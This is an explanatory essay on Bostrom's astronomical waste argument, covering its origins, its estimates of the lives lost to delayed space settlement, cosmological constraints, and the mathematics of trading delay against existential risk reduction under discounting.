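# The Astronomical Waste Argument: Why Total Utilitarians Were Told to Put Safety Before Speed

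## What does the argument say?

The astronomical waste argument is a utilitarian argument about how much the speed of technological progress matters compared with its safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper in the journal *Utilitas*. He starts from the fact that almost all the energy in the universe goes unused. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could settle the regions around stars and use their energy to support a vast number of people with good lives. Each year of delay before settlement therefore means a year of good lives that nobody gets to live. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should still care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about how soon. Her main aim should be to prevent disasters that would rule it out for good, rather than to develop the necessary technology as fast as possible.

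### The concepts involved

Total utilitarians hold that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. On this view, the world is better if a couple have a child who lives happily and makes nobody else worse off. A happy life near a distant star in ten million years adds as much to the sum as an equally happy life in Leeds today, so the argument counts the vast number of lives that could be lived across space and far into the future.

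Many people reject the idea that extra happy people make the world better. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, and creating another happy person is not in itself a gain. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, the philosopher Roberts (2025) holds that, other things being equal, a world in which she has a third child is exactly as good as one in which she doesn't. The disagreement matters most for extinction, which total utilitarians consider bad chiefly because all the future people would never live. On the person-affecting view as Bostrom formulates it, extinction is bad only because of its effect on past or ongoing lives. He addresses most of the paper to total utilitarians and keeps the last section for the person-affecting case, where speed regains much of its importance.

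The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, so someone who maximises expected value would choose it over a certain rescue of 50. Bostrom needs expected value to compare the fairly sure loss from some years of delay with the uncertain loss of the whole future.

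The last concept, existential risk, comes from a paper Bostrom had published a year earlier, *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, but neither qualifies, because humanity could recover.

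Besides extinction, Bostrom's definition covers "technological arrest", in which people go on living but never develop advanced technology, and futures in which a technologically advanced civilisation slowly loses everything we value. This breadth matters for the 2003 argument because humans could survive on Earth until the Sun made it uninhabitable, but if they never left, nearly all the lives Bostrom has in mind would never exist.

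### The steps

Bostrom first estimates how many lives the unused resources could support. He makes one estimate for minds that run on computers around the stars and a more cautious one for biological humans. Even the cautious estimate is more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. He says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge.

He then argues that if those lives would have been worth living, a utilitarian has to treat their absence as a correspondingly huge loss. The loss is unusual because nobody dies or suffers when a star burns unused. The paper's subtitle calls it an opportunity cost, the economist's term for the value of what one gives up by doing something else or waiting.

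Suppose someone improves technology, or the economic productivity behind it, just enough to bring space settlement forward by one second. By this reckoning, she has done more good than almost any other philanthropist could hope to do. Bostrom grants that this appears to be a utilitarian argument for moving as fast as possible.

Someone who wants to maximise the expected number of worthwhile lives must also count the chance that an existential catastrophe prevents settlement altogether. The calculation so far leaves this out because it assumes settlement will happen and considers only the date. A catastrophe would eliminate practically all of the future, whereas delay would eliminate only a small fraction of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. On Bostrom's figures, reducing existential risk by one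 percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

So even the slightest effect an action has on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect it has on the timing. Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and says that they can simplify the instruction to maximise expected utility into the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He had proposed a similar principle in 2002 called maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, for anyone acting out of concern for humankind. In 2003 he makes the stronger claim that utilitarianism itself recommends reducing existential risk in practice.

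Bostrom still holds that delay does enormous harm, but he considers existential disaster worse. He also does not recommend giving up on advanced technology. In the 2002 paper, he had argued that the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries come mostly from the products of advanced civilisation, but that without technology humanity has no chance of avoiding existential disaster, because he counts permanent stagnation as one.

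### What the argument takes for granted

The first premise is that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom regards this as an undemanding assumption. People commonly suppose that human lives are typically worthwhile even today, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster of galaxies could presumably also provide the minimum conditions for a decent life.

Bostrom also needs value to add up across people, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are already happy. He allows that welfare may include more than happiness, such as meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. He also allows that some goods might not scale with population. If variety among people is valuable in itself, for instance, the trillionth person may add less of it than the tenth. He thinks the conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what matters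 does add up.

The argument also requires that we don't heavily discount the future. Pure time discounting means counting a benefit for less just because it comes later, and utilitarians commonly reject it. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would still hold under a mild version. In a footnote, he concedes that utilitarians may have to compromise on rejecting it if our actions could affect an infinite number of people, but he sets that possibility aside.

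The argument also assumes that settlement is feasible and that nobody else has already taken the territory. When a reader of the 2002 online version pointed out that Bostrom was assuming an unoccupied supercluster, Bostrom (2002) replied by email that he had kept to this region because it was enough to make his point. Some people think more distant regions are considerably more likely to be inhabited, and he didn't want his argument to depend on those people being wrong.

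Finally, the argument requires that human action can change the probability of settlement. Bostrom says only that if our actions affect this probability, that effect dominates. If the probability were fixed, we could influence only the timing, and the case for speed would return. Bostrom clearly thinks that it isn't fixed and that there is plenty of risk to reduce. In the 2002 paper, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

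### Where it came from

Part of the reasoning was almost twenty years old. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If we compare that whole possible history to a day, he wrote, what has happened so far takes up a fraction of a second (a little under half a second, assuming 5,000 years of civilisation and a billion to come). The survivors of the first war could still go on to have the rest of that history, but the second war would leave no one to continue it.

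Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the immense reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum, would point to the loss of what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just world community. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, takes the lost progress in moral philosophy to be Parfit's main reason. The passage's place in a discussion of how young secular ethics is supports that reading, but Parfit gives the utilitarian reason first and doesn't rank the two. He was not a total utilitarian himself, because he thought that both the quality and the quantity of lives have value, not quantity alone. So the belief that extinction is uniquely bad had support from outside total utilitarianism well before Bostrom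 wrote.

Parfit considered only life on Earth and did not discuss delay. Ćirković (2002), an astronomer in Belgrade, did so in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. He assumed that an advanced civilisation would want to maximise its total of "observer-moments", brief stretches of one observer's experience. The total depends on how many observers exist at each time and how densely such moments fill their existence, summed over the civilisation's lifetime. Cosmologists had recently found evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which limits how far a civilisation can ever reach and makes an early start more valuable. From the rate at which starlight carries away usable energy, Ćirković estimated that we lose on the order of 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes for each century we delay settling our supercluster.

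Ćirković and Bostrom drew different lessons from this. Ćirković warned that too conservative an approach to space settlement might forfeit a substantial fraction of all possible observer-moments. He treated existential risk as another reason to hurry, because a civilisation confined to a small region is easier to destroy. Bostrom cites the estimate in his first footnote, then argues that the loss from any realistic delay is astronomical as a number but tiny as a fraction. He in effect combines Parfit's comparison of survival with extinction and Ćirković's comparison of early settlement with late, and asks which difference is bigger.

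In February 2002 the philosopher Mark Walker, who edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, invited contributions to an online symposium on "practical cosmology", the study of the role of intelligence in the evolution of the universe. Walker (2002) listed sample questions in *A Call for Papers*, including how many sentient beings the universe can support. On 1 June he announced Ćirković's and Bostrom's papers as the first two of the symposium, more than a year before *Utilitas* printed Bostrom's. Three more followed, all on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Discussion took place on the Extropians' mailing list.

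The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom credits the institute with bringing scattered groups of futurists together and calls its mailing list perhaps its most important product. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference in 1994. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of building things atom by atom with molecular machines, also spoke there.

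In the footnotes of the *Utilitas* paper, Bostrom cites Drexler for the technology that could turn a star's output into computing power, and Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the processing power of a human brain. He cites all three again, along with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, for the idea that revolutionary technology might arrive within the lifetime of people now alive. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The only moral philosopher Bostrom cites in the notes is Richard Brandt, on time discounting, and he doesn't mention Parfit there.

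The main argument does not depend on these forecasters being right. For a total utilitarian, it makes little difference whether settlement begins in 50 years or 50,000, as long as it can begin eventually. The near-term predictions matter to the person-affecting version, which depends on whether anyone now alive could live to benefit.

### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

In Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" means the value lost while space settlement is delayed. Many later writers use the phrase for the loss if settlement never happens or goes badly wrong. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives examples of this shift. Carl Shulman writes of the expected astronomical waste if a sudden asteroid impact made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal writes that extinction itself would be an astronomical waste. LessWrong's entry *Astronomical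 waste* allows both readings. It first defines the waste as the opportunities we lose by "not colonizing the universe", which could mean not yet or not ever, and then describes the energy we lose each year.

The shift in meaning is understandable, since both losses are astronomical and the same paper discusses both. But Bostrom tells utilitarians to rank astronomical waste in the original sense, the loss from delay, below astronomical waste in the newer sense, the loss from failed or flawed settlement. A reader who learns that "astronomical waste" should dominate our priorities, and then looks up the definition in the paper, could therefore conclude that Bostrom wanted humanity to hurry. The term suggested on the EA Forum page for the loss from failed or flawed settlement is "astronomical stakes", so that "astronomical waste" can go back to its original meaning.

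## How many lives does delay cost, and where do the figures come from?

Bostrom's paper gives three figures for the lives lost per century of delay. All three are for the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. The largest, about 10⁴⁶, is Ćirković's. Bostrom's own figures are 10³⁸ for minds that run on computers and 10²³ for biological people.

### Ćirković's estimate from escaping starlight

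The supercluster gives off at least as much light as a trillion Suns, or about 10⁴⁸ joules per century. A civilisation could capture this energy and use it to compute. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. A century of starlight could therefore power about 5 × 10⁷⁰ erasures.

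Ćirković gets the same number from an equivalent formula in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of his 2002 paper. He assumes the civilisation would use a tenth of the energy for computation, and divides the result by 10²³ bits, physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being. That gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes per century.

Bostrom doesn't rely on Ćirković's estimate because he wants a lower bound. He objects that it assumes a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes remotely close to doing. The factor of a tenth in the longer version does little to answer this objection, since a tenth of the thermodynamic limit is still far beyond any known machine.

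The final division looks even more doubtful, because the number of bits in a person isn't the number it takes to live a life. A human body giving off 200 watts at room temperature produces roughly 10²³ bits of entropy every second, so Dyson's number looks closer to the amount needed for one second of life than for a lifetime. At that rate, a century of starlight could support 5 × 10⁴⁶ seconds of life, or about 10³⁷ lives of a hundred years each, which is a little below Bostrom's own figure for minds on computers.

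### Bostrom's own two estimates

Bostrom estimates that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars. He assumes that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so computers around all the stars could perform 10⁵⁵. A human brain is typically estimated to perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds that could run at once.

He calls this 10³⁸ lives per century. That is right only if a life lasts about a century, so that the whole population is replaced once in that time, an assumption he never states. If people lived for fifty years, the same computers would support twice as many lives per century. If they lived for a thousand, there would be a tenth as many, though it would be odd to conclude that delay had become less bad. Counting years of life avoids the problem, because each year of delay loses 10³⁸ of them however long people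 live.

A century is about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so 10³⁸ lives per century is 3.2 × 10²⁸ per second. Bostrom writes "about 10²⁹", which is narrowly the nearest power of ten. In the next section he writes "more than 10²⁹", which is too high by a factor of three.

For the biological estimate, Bostrom supposes that 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean 3.2 × 10¹³ lives lost. He rounds this down to "over 10¹³". His phrase "over ten trillion" is correct, though "over thirty trillion" would be too.

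### How solid are the inputs?

The number of stars and their light output come from astronomy. The figure of 10¹³ stars is rough, but an error of a factor of ten would not change the argument.

The 10⁴² operations per second are engineering conjecture. Bostrom takes the figure from "Matrioshka Brains", a manuscript by Robert Bradbury. The name refers to Russian dolls: Bradbury imagined shells of computers nested around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Building them would require the molecular manufacturing that Drexler described, which nobody has achieved. The figure does at least respect thermodynamics. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which at 10⁴² operations per second leaves 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for each operation. That is over 100,000 times the minimum price of erasing a bit at room temperature. (Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the average may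 be somewhat lower.)

The brain's processing power is also an estimate, and Moravec's estimate is lower, which would make the number of lives higher. Bostrom gives no source for the figure of 10¹⁰ people per star, which he introduces with the word "suppose".

The computing estimate rests on the philosophical assumption that a simulated mind has experiences and its life has value, which no measurement of stars or processors can settle. Bostrom thinks such minds could have experiences indistinguishable from ours, but he offers the biological estimate so that the argument doesn't depend on this assumption. That estimate is 10¹⁵ times smaller, but it still comes to some thirty trillion lives lost per second of delay. Both estimates also assume that the lives would be good ones.

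### Later estimates

Bostrom's later figures can't be compared directly with those from 2003 because they are totals for the whole future rather than rates of loss. In 2013 he considered a scenario in which humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, and each lived a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that self-copying probes could reach roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, depending on the probes' speed, before cosmic expansion put the rest out of range. If a tenth of those stars have a planet that people could make habitable, and each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, 10²⁰ stars would support 10³⁵ lives of a century each. This assumes a hundredth as many people per star as the 2003 biological estimate, but vastly more stars.

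For digital minds, Bostrom estimated a total of at least 10⁸⁵ operations. A century of thought at 10¹⁷ operations per second takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the total would support at least 10⁵⁸ lives of that length. One forum commenter objected that future digital beings might be copyable, nearly immortal or organised in swarms, and that a count of human-sized lives might then be a poor measure of the value at stake.

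*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) bases its estimates on available energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If the Earth's share can support 11 billion people, the Sun's whole output could support about 2 × 10¹⁹. For digital people, Newberry assumes that each needs 20 watts, the power of a human brain, and only 1% of the starlight is available to them. The table gives his capacities in lives per century so that they can be compared with Bostrom's 2003 figures.

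| Region | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ (recalculated: 10³⁰) | 10³⁴ |
| All galaxies we could affect | 10³⁵ (recalculated: 10⁴⁰) | 10⁴⁴ |

The recalculated entries correct an apparent slip. Newberry says that he multiplies the Solar System's capacity, 2 × 10¹⁹, by the number of stars in the Milky Way, about 10¹¹. That gives 2 × 10³⁰, but he reports 10²⁵. The missing factor of 100,000 carries over into the last row and makes his biological totals too low. He calls the report a working draft that likely contains errors.

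Bostrom places 10¹⁰ people around each star, which is small compared with these capacities. That is roughly one Earth's population per star, and it leaves nearly all the starlight unused. His digital figure is 10²⁵ minds per star, almost exactly what you get by dividing the Sun's entire output by 20 watts. Most of the gap between his two estimates could therefore come from using all of a star's light instead of the small fraction that falls on one planet, without exotic gains in efficiency.

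Newberry multiplies each capacity by an expected duration to get a total number of lives, which reaches 10⁵⁴ for digital people across all the galaxies we could affect. The durations depend on how much risk humanity continues to face, which is separate from how many people the stars could support.

### Could anyone settle the supercluster?

The known laws of physics seem to allow a civilisation to settle other galaxies. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, say this would require spacecraft that can cross between galaxies, build copies of themselves from whatever they find, and carry out general instructions. The civilisation would only have to launch the first craft, because each arrival could send out more. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, cite earlier work by two of them which found that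 one solar system's resources would be enough to send such craft to nearly every star system in a sizeable part of the visible universe.

The engineering would still be very difficult. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that a craft would have to survive in empty space for millions of years and then slow down at the far end. The faster the craft flies, the more dangerous dust becomes. He thinks the journey would be particularly hard for biological humans, and that is a problem for the biological estimate unless machines go ahead and raise people on arrival. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter that it could reach at nearly the speed of light. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, it might never escape the Milky Way.

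The Virgo cluster, at the centre of the supercluster, is about 50 million light years away. At half the speed of light, the trip takes 100 million years. Bostrom writes as if settlers would fill the whole supercluster on a single date, but this doesn't affect his result, because if the first ships leave a second later, they arrive everywhere a second later and every star goes unused for one more second.

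### What does the expansion of the universe take away?

The supercluster will not hold together. Nagamine and Loeb (2003), in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated the future of our cosmic neighbourhood and found that the matter around our position drifts towards the Virgo cluster but never falls in. A newer simulation, *SLOW IV* (2024), also found that our Local Group (the Milky Way and its few dozen companion galaxies) lies outside the region that will collapse together, and that cosmic expansion will carry it away from the rest.

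This undermines Ćirković's premise that a civilisation in a typical position could manage a whole supercluster, which he took to be the largest structure that gravity holds together. But settlers would still have plenty of time to get there, since Ord calculates that the Local Group won't lose contact with its neighbours for about 150 billion years. People could settle the supercluster piece by piece, though the pieces would later lose contact for good. Bostrom's estimate doesn't require the settlements to stay in touch, because it only adds up the lives around each star.

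The expansion of the universe causes a second kind of loss by carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord's "affectable universe" is everything that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach, a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years that contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Bostrom's 10¹³ stars are at most a hundred-millionth of that. If we measure distances by where galaxies are now, the radius shrinks by about one light year per year. A small percentage change in a sphere's radius changes its volume by about three times that percentage, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in five billion, which is roughly three galaxies. Waiting 10 million years would put 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

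Ord counts galaxies that settlers can never reach if we wait, whereas Bostrom counts the starlight that escapes during the delay, even from stars that settlers later reach. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases about 5.7% of its mass as energy. Ord suspects that if a civilisation could harness anything like that much, the starlight lost before it arrived would be an insignificant share of the energy it could use. That starlight would still be enough for all the lives in Bostrom's estimates.

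A civilisation may also have no need to use its energy soon. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could get up to 10³⁰ times as much computation from the same energy if it waited more than a trillion years. Such a civilisation would want to secure its resources early but use them to support most of its lives much later. Waiting to use energy would then be prudent, and the waste would come from stars burning fuel before anyone arrived to save it. Ord notes that other physicists dispute this strategy, and that hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures.

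All of Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Astronomers have recently had reason to doubt this. In June 2026, Lea reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the evidence for acceleration had withstood a challenge. In September, Lea described new evidence that dark energy changes over time in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. Schilling (2026) raises the remote possibility in *Dark energy could be fading* that expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. Ord expects roughly similar results as long as the acceleration continues. If it stopped for good and space kept expanding, no galaxy would ever pass permanently out of reach, so the loss of three galaxies a year would disappear. A collapse would limit the time available to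 everyone.

### What if someone else gets there first?

The calculations so far assume that the stars are uninhabited, which is a safer assumption because Bostrom counted only one supercluster. If there are other civilisations, they might already hold some of the territory, leaving less for us to gain. They might also settle whatever we did not, and a total utilitarian would value their lives as much as ours if they were equally good.

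Olson and Ord apply a contested principle, the self-indication assumption, to the fact that our region of space appears empty. Under this principle, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers have evidence like ours. More civilisations can find themselves in empty space if few civilisations expand, or if they expand slowly. The principle therefore lowers both the probability that a civilisation like ours will ever expand and the speed at which we should expect it to travel. Someone who initially thought the speed limit on expansion was equally likely to be a tenth or nine tenths of the speed of light should end up thinking the lower limit 729 times more likely. A search of the sky that found nobody would reverse part of this shift.

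The post *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) estimates that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would take 84% of the resources we would have used, on its best guess, or 64% on a more conservative one. The conservative figure comes from an earlier model by Finnveden, in which humanity gets about 5% of the universe it could reach, and 36% of that share would otherwise go unused.

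Both percentages assume that a very large universe contains exact copies of us. They also depend on the controversial view that we should count what all the copies do as part of the effect of our choice. Possible universes where civilisations like ours are common contain more copies, so they get more weight, and space in them is crowded. Someone who counts only what she causes should give much more weight to the empty universes, and the post concludes that the hypothesis is mostly incorrect for her. On either view, resources may decay before other civilisations reach them, which would lower the percentages. On the other hand, the Earth has perhaps one or two billion habitable years left, in which another intelligent species could evolve and take our place.

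These percentages apply if we never settle space, and they are less relevant to delay. If we set out late, neighbouring civilisations might settle some of the galaxies at the edge of our reach, and a total utilitarian could count those as saved. But nobody can recover the light that nearby stars give off before anyone reaches them.

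## Why would a small cut in risk outweigh millions of years of delay?

Although Bostrom estimates that every second of delay loses trillions of potential lives, he thinks a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years if it makes existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely. He doesn't show how he arrived at the ten-million-year figure, but a short calculation reproduces it.

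### The exchange rate

Let p be the probability that our descendants eventually settle space, and T the number of years they could use its resources if they started as early as possible. If each year is equally valuable, the expected value of the future is proportional to p × T. A delay of D years reduces this to p(T − D), because the delay doesn't change when the stars burn out.

Suppose that by waiting D years we could raise the probability of settlement from p to p + d. Waiting is worthwhile if (p + d)(T − D) is greater than pT, which means that D must be less than

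Td/(p + d).

Bostrom says only that the lifespan of galaxies is measured in billions of years, so we can take T to be one billion years. If the extra percentage point raises p from 0.99 to 1, the longest acceptable delay is exactly 10 million years. If it raises p from 0.50 to 0.51, the limit is about 20 million years. Because p + d can't exceed 1, the limit for a billion-year future is never below 10 million years, which is why Bostrom can say "over" 10 million.

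The comparison comes out the same whether 10¹³ or 10²⁹ lives are lost per second of delay, because that number multiplies both sides.

Someone pessimistic about our chances of settlement should be willing to wait longer to improve them. We lose something by delaying only if settlement eventually happens, so the expected loss shrinks as settlement becomes less likely, while an extra percentage point of probability is worth the same whatever the starting chance. If the chance were only 1%, it would be worth giving up as much as half of all the usable time to raise it to 2%.

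Ord gives a similar rule in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Bringing progress forward shifts the curve to the left, while reducing a near-term existential risk multiplies the whole expected area. If humanity spends most of its future on a high plateau, bringing progress forward is better only when the years gained, as a fraction of humanity's lifespan, exceed the proportional increase in its chance of survival. In Ord's example, cutting a 20% risk to 19% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, a proportional increase of 1.25%. In a billion-year future, we would have to bring progress forward by 12.5 million years to do as much good.

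The calculation makes waiting look better than it is by ignoring any risk that humanity faces in the meantime. It also assumes that a civilisation is safe once it has settled space, which exaggerates the loss from delay. If such a civilisation might die out before the stars burn out, it is less likely to reach the final years that it would lose by waiting.

### Longer, shorter and growing futures

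The acceptable delay is proportional to T, and estimates of T vary widely. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives over 200,000 more years if we last as long as a typical mammalian species, a billion years if we last until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and trillions if we last until the final ordinary stars form. The table shows how long a delay a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify under several assumptions.

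| Usable time | From 0.50 to 0.51 | From 0.99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 3,900 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 million years | 20,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 20 million years | 10 million years |
| 1 billion years, value growing as the cube of time | 5 million years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 billion years, galaxies receding | 16 million years | 8 million years |
| 1 trillion years, galaxies receding | 100 million years | 50 million years |

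The cubic case assumes that settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Since the end date is fixed, a late start loses them the years at the end, when their civilisation would have been largest. Under cubic growth the final year is worth four times the average year, so the acceptable delay falls to about a quarter of the original. Ord suggests that growth might instead be quadratic, if each new place provides a fixed stock of resources rather than a steady flow. The acceptable delay is then about a third of the original. With either kind of growth, Bostrom's "over 10 million years" therefore requires a future of several billion years, which is still within the lifespan of galaxies.

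Exponential growth would change the result. If value grew by 1% a year until a fixed end date, each year of delay would reduce the future's total value by about 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only a year or two of delay. But 1% annual growth for a billion years would multiply the starting value by a number with more than four million digits, and no amount of starlight could support that. Ord also doubts that intrinsic value could grow exponentially for so long.

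The recession of the galaxies has a much smaller effect. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that what matters is the fraction we lose, about one part in five billion a year, though he acknowledges that losing whole galaxies every year seems to call for "a grand strategy of haste". This loss makes only a modest difference over a billion-year future but matters more if the future is very long. With a trillion usable years, the simple formula would allow a delay of 20 billion years for a one-percentage-point cut in risk, but nearly all the galaxies would be out of reach by then. Accounting for recession lowers the limit to about 100 million years.

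The EA Forum topic page estimates the loss from the age of the universe instead. The universe has existed for about ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect its resources to decay much faster than one part in ten billion a year. A decade's delay would then reduce the attainable value by about a billionth. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would reduce the expected value by a thousandth, a million times as much.

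### Is the slightest effect on risk enough?

Bostrom goes further than the exchange rate when he says that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. With a billion usable years and settlement otherwise nearly certain, a cut in risk of about one in a billion offsets a one-year delay, and a cut of about 3 in 10¹⁷ offsets a one-second delay. Both figures are halved if the probability of settlement is 0.50.

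Taken literally, Bostrom's claim is false. When settlement is nearly certain, cutting the risk by one in a trillion justifies a delay of only about nine hours. Delaying settlement by a year to achieve that cut would make the expected future worse.

His reason is that any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. A change in risk of only about three in a hundred million would outweigh even a thirty-year delay, so if an action changes the risk by one in a million, we can ignore its effect on timing. But this reasoning limits how much we can affect timing without showing that our effect on risk has any minimum size. A single donor or engineer may have a minute effect on both, and the answer then depends on which is easier to change.

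In his chapter, Ord guesses that bringing everything forward by a year might take an effort comparable to everyone alive working on it for a year. If that's right, the same effort would do more good spent on safety, provided it cut existential risk by more than one in a billion. For example, if the risk is 3% and a year's work by all eight billion of us would remove a hundredth of it, the reduction would be 0.03 percentage points, or 300,000 times the break-even amount. Ord considers even a one-in-a-million improvement, the break-even for a million-year future, much more achievable than a year's advance. These are guesses about how easily we can change things, and we can't replace them with estimates of the size of the universe.

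Some people doubt that we can predictably change the long-run odds. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that claims to know a policy's effects over billions of years are not credible. He says that anyone who justifies delaying AI development by its effects on the far future would have to show that the delay produces a permanent and predictable improvement, rather than just postponing a transition that will happen anyway. He would accept a one-year delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. He therefore considers a one-point cut worth less than ten years of delay, while Bostrom considers it worth over ten million years.

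If Barnett is right about prediction, his doubt weakens both sides of Bostrom's comparison, the case for speed as well as the case for safety. A total utilitarian gains from a head start only if it lasts until settlement, and it may not. If someone makes a discovery this year that someone else would have made next year, the date of settlement might not change. Barnett's own case for speed rests mainly on the benefits to people alive today.

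### What discounting does to the comparison

So far, a life has counted equally whenever someone lives it. Under pure time discounting at rate s, a life t years from now has a weight of e^(−st). A delay of D years multiplies the value of everything after settlement by e^(−sD). If the resources last long enough for us to ignore the end date, waiting is worthwhile as long as D is less than

ln((p + d)/p)/s.

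If the chance of survival rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the acceptable delay is about two years at a discount rate of 1% a year. At a rate of one billionth a year, it is about 20 million years, or roughly 12 million if resources run out after a billion years. The economist William Nordhaus uses a pure discount rate of 1.5%, according to Mogensen in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*. At that rate, the acceptable delay is about sixteen months.

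When future value is discounted at 1% a year, the length of the future, T, no longer appears in the formula. Whether the future lasts ten thousand years or ten billion makes almost no difference to the trade-off, because nearly all of its discounted value falls in the first few centuries after settlement. The break-even change in risk for a one-year delay rises ten-million-fold, from half a billionth to half a percentage point.

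Bostrom thinks his conclusion would survive mild discounting. If he means that the stakes would stay huge, he may be right even at 1%. Newberry estimated that the Sun's whole output could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Suppose they would all be alive a thousand years from now. At 1% a year, each would count for about 1/22,000 of a person today, but together they would still count for over 100,000 times the present population. (The more distant stars would count for practically nothing, since settlers would need at least 50 million years to reach the Virgo cluster.)

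The lopsided preference for safety over speed is much more fragile. It depends on the fraction of the future we lose by waiting, which a 1% discount rate sets at about 1% a year, however many people the future holds. To keep the acceptable delay at ten million years when p starts at 0.50, the discount rate could be no higher than about two billionths a year. At an ordinary rate like 1%, a utilitarian would still accept some delay for safety, waiting up to 18 years to raise the chance of settlement from 50% to 60%. But she could no longer call safety priority number one, two, three and four, because a delay of a few decades could easily lose more value than the added safety gained.

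### Should we discount future lives?

Economists usually discount future consumption at a rate of δ + ηg, where δ is the rate of pure time preference, η reflects how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate. The ηg term makes sense for money, because an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Bostrom's argument counts lives and wellbeing instead, so only δ matters.

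The economist Nicholas Stern discounts future welfare at a rate (δ) of 0.1% a year, but only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, not because he thinks later welfare matters less. Bostrom's comparison already includes that chance in the probability of settlement, so a utilitarian who also discounted for it would count it twice.

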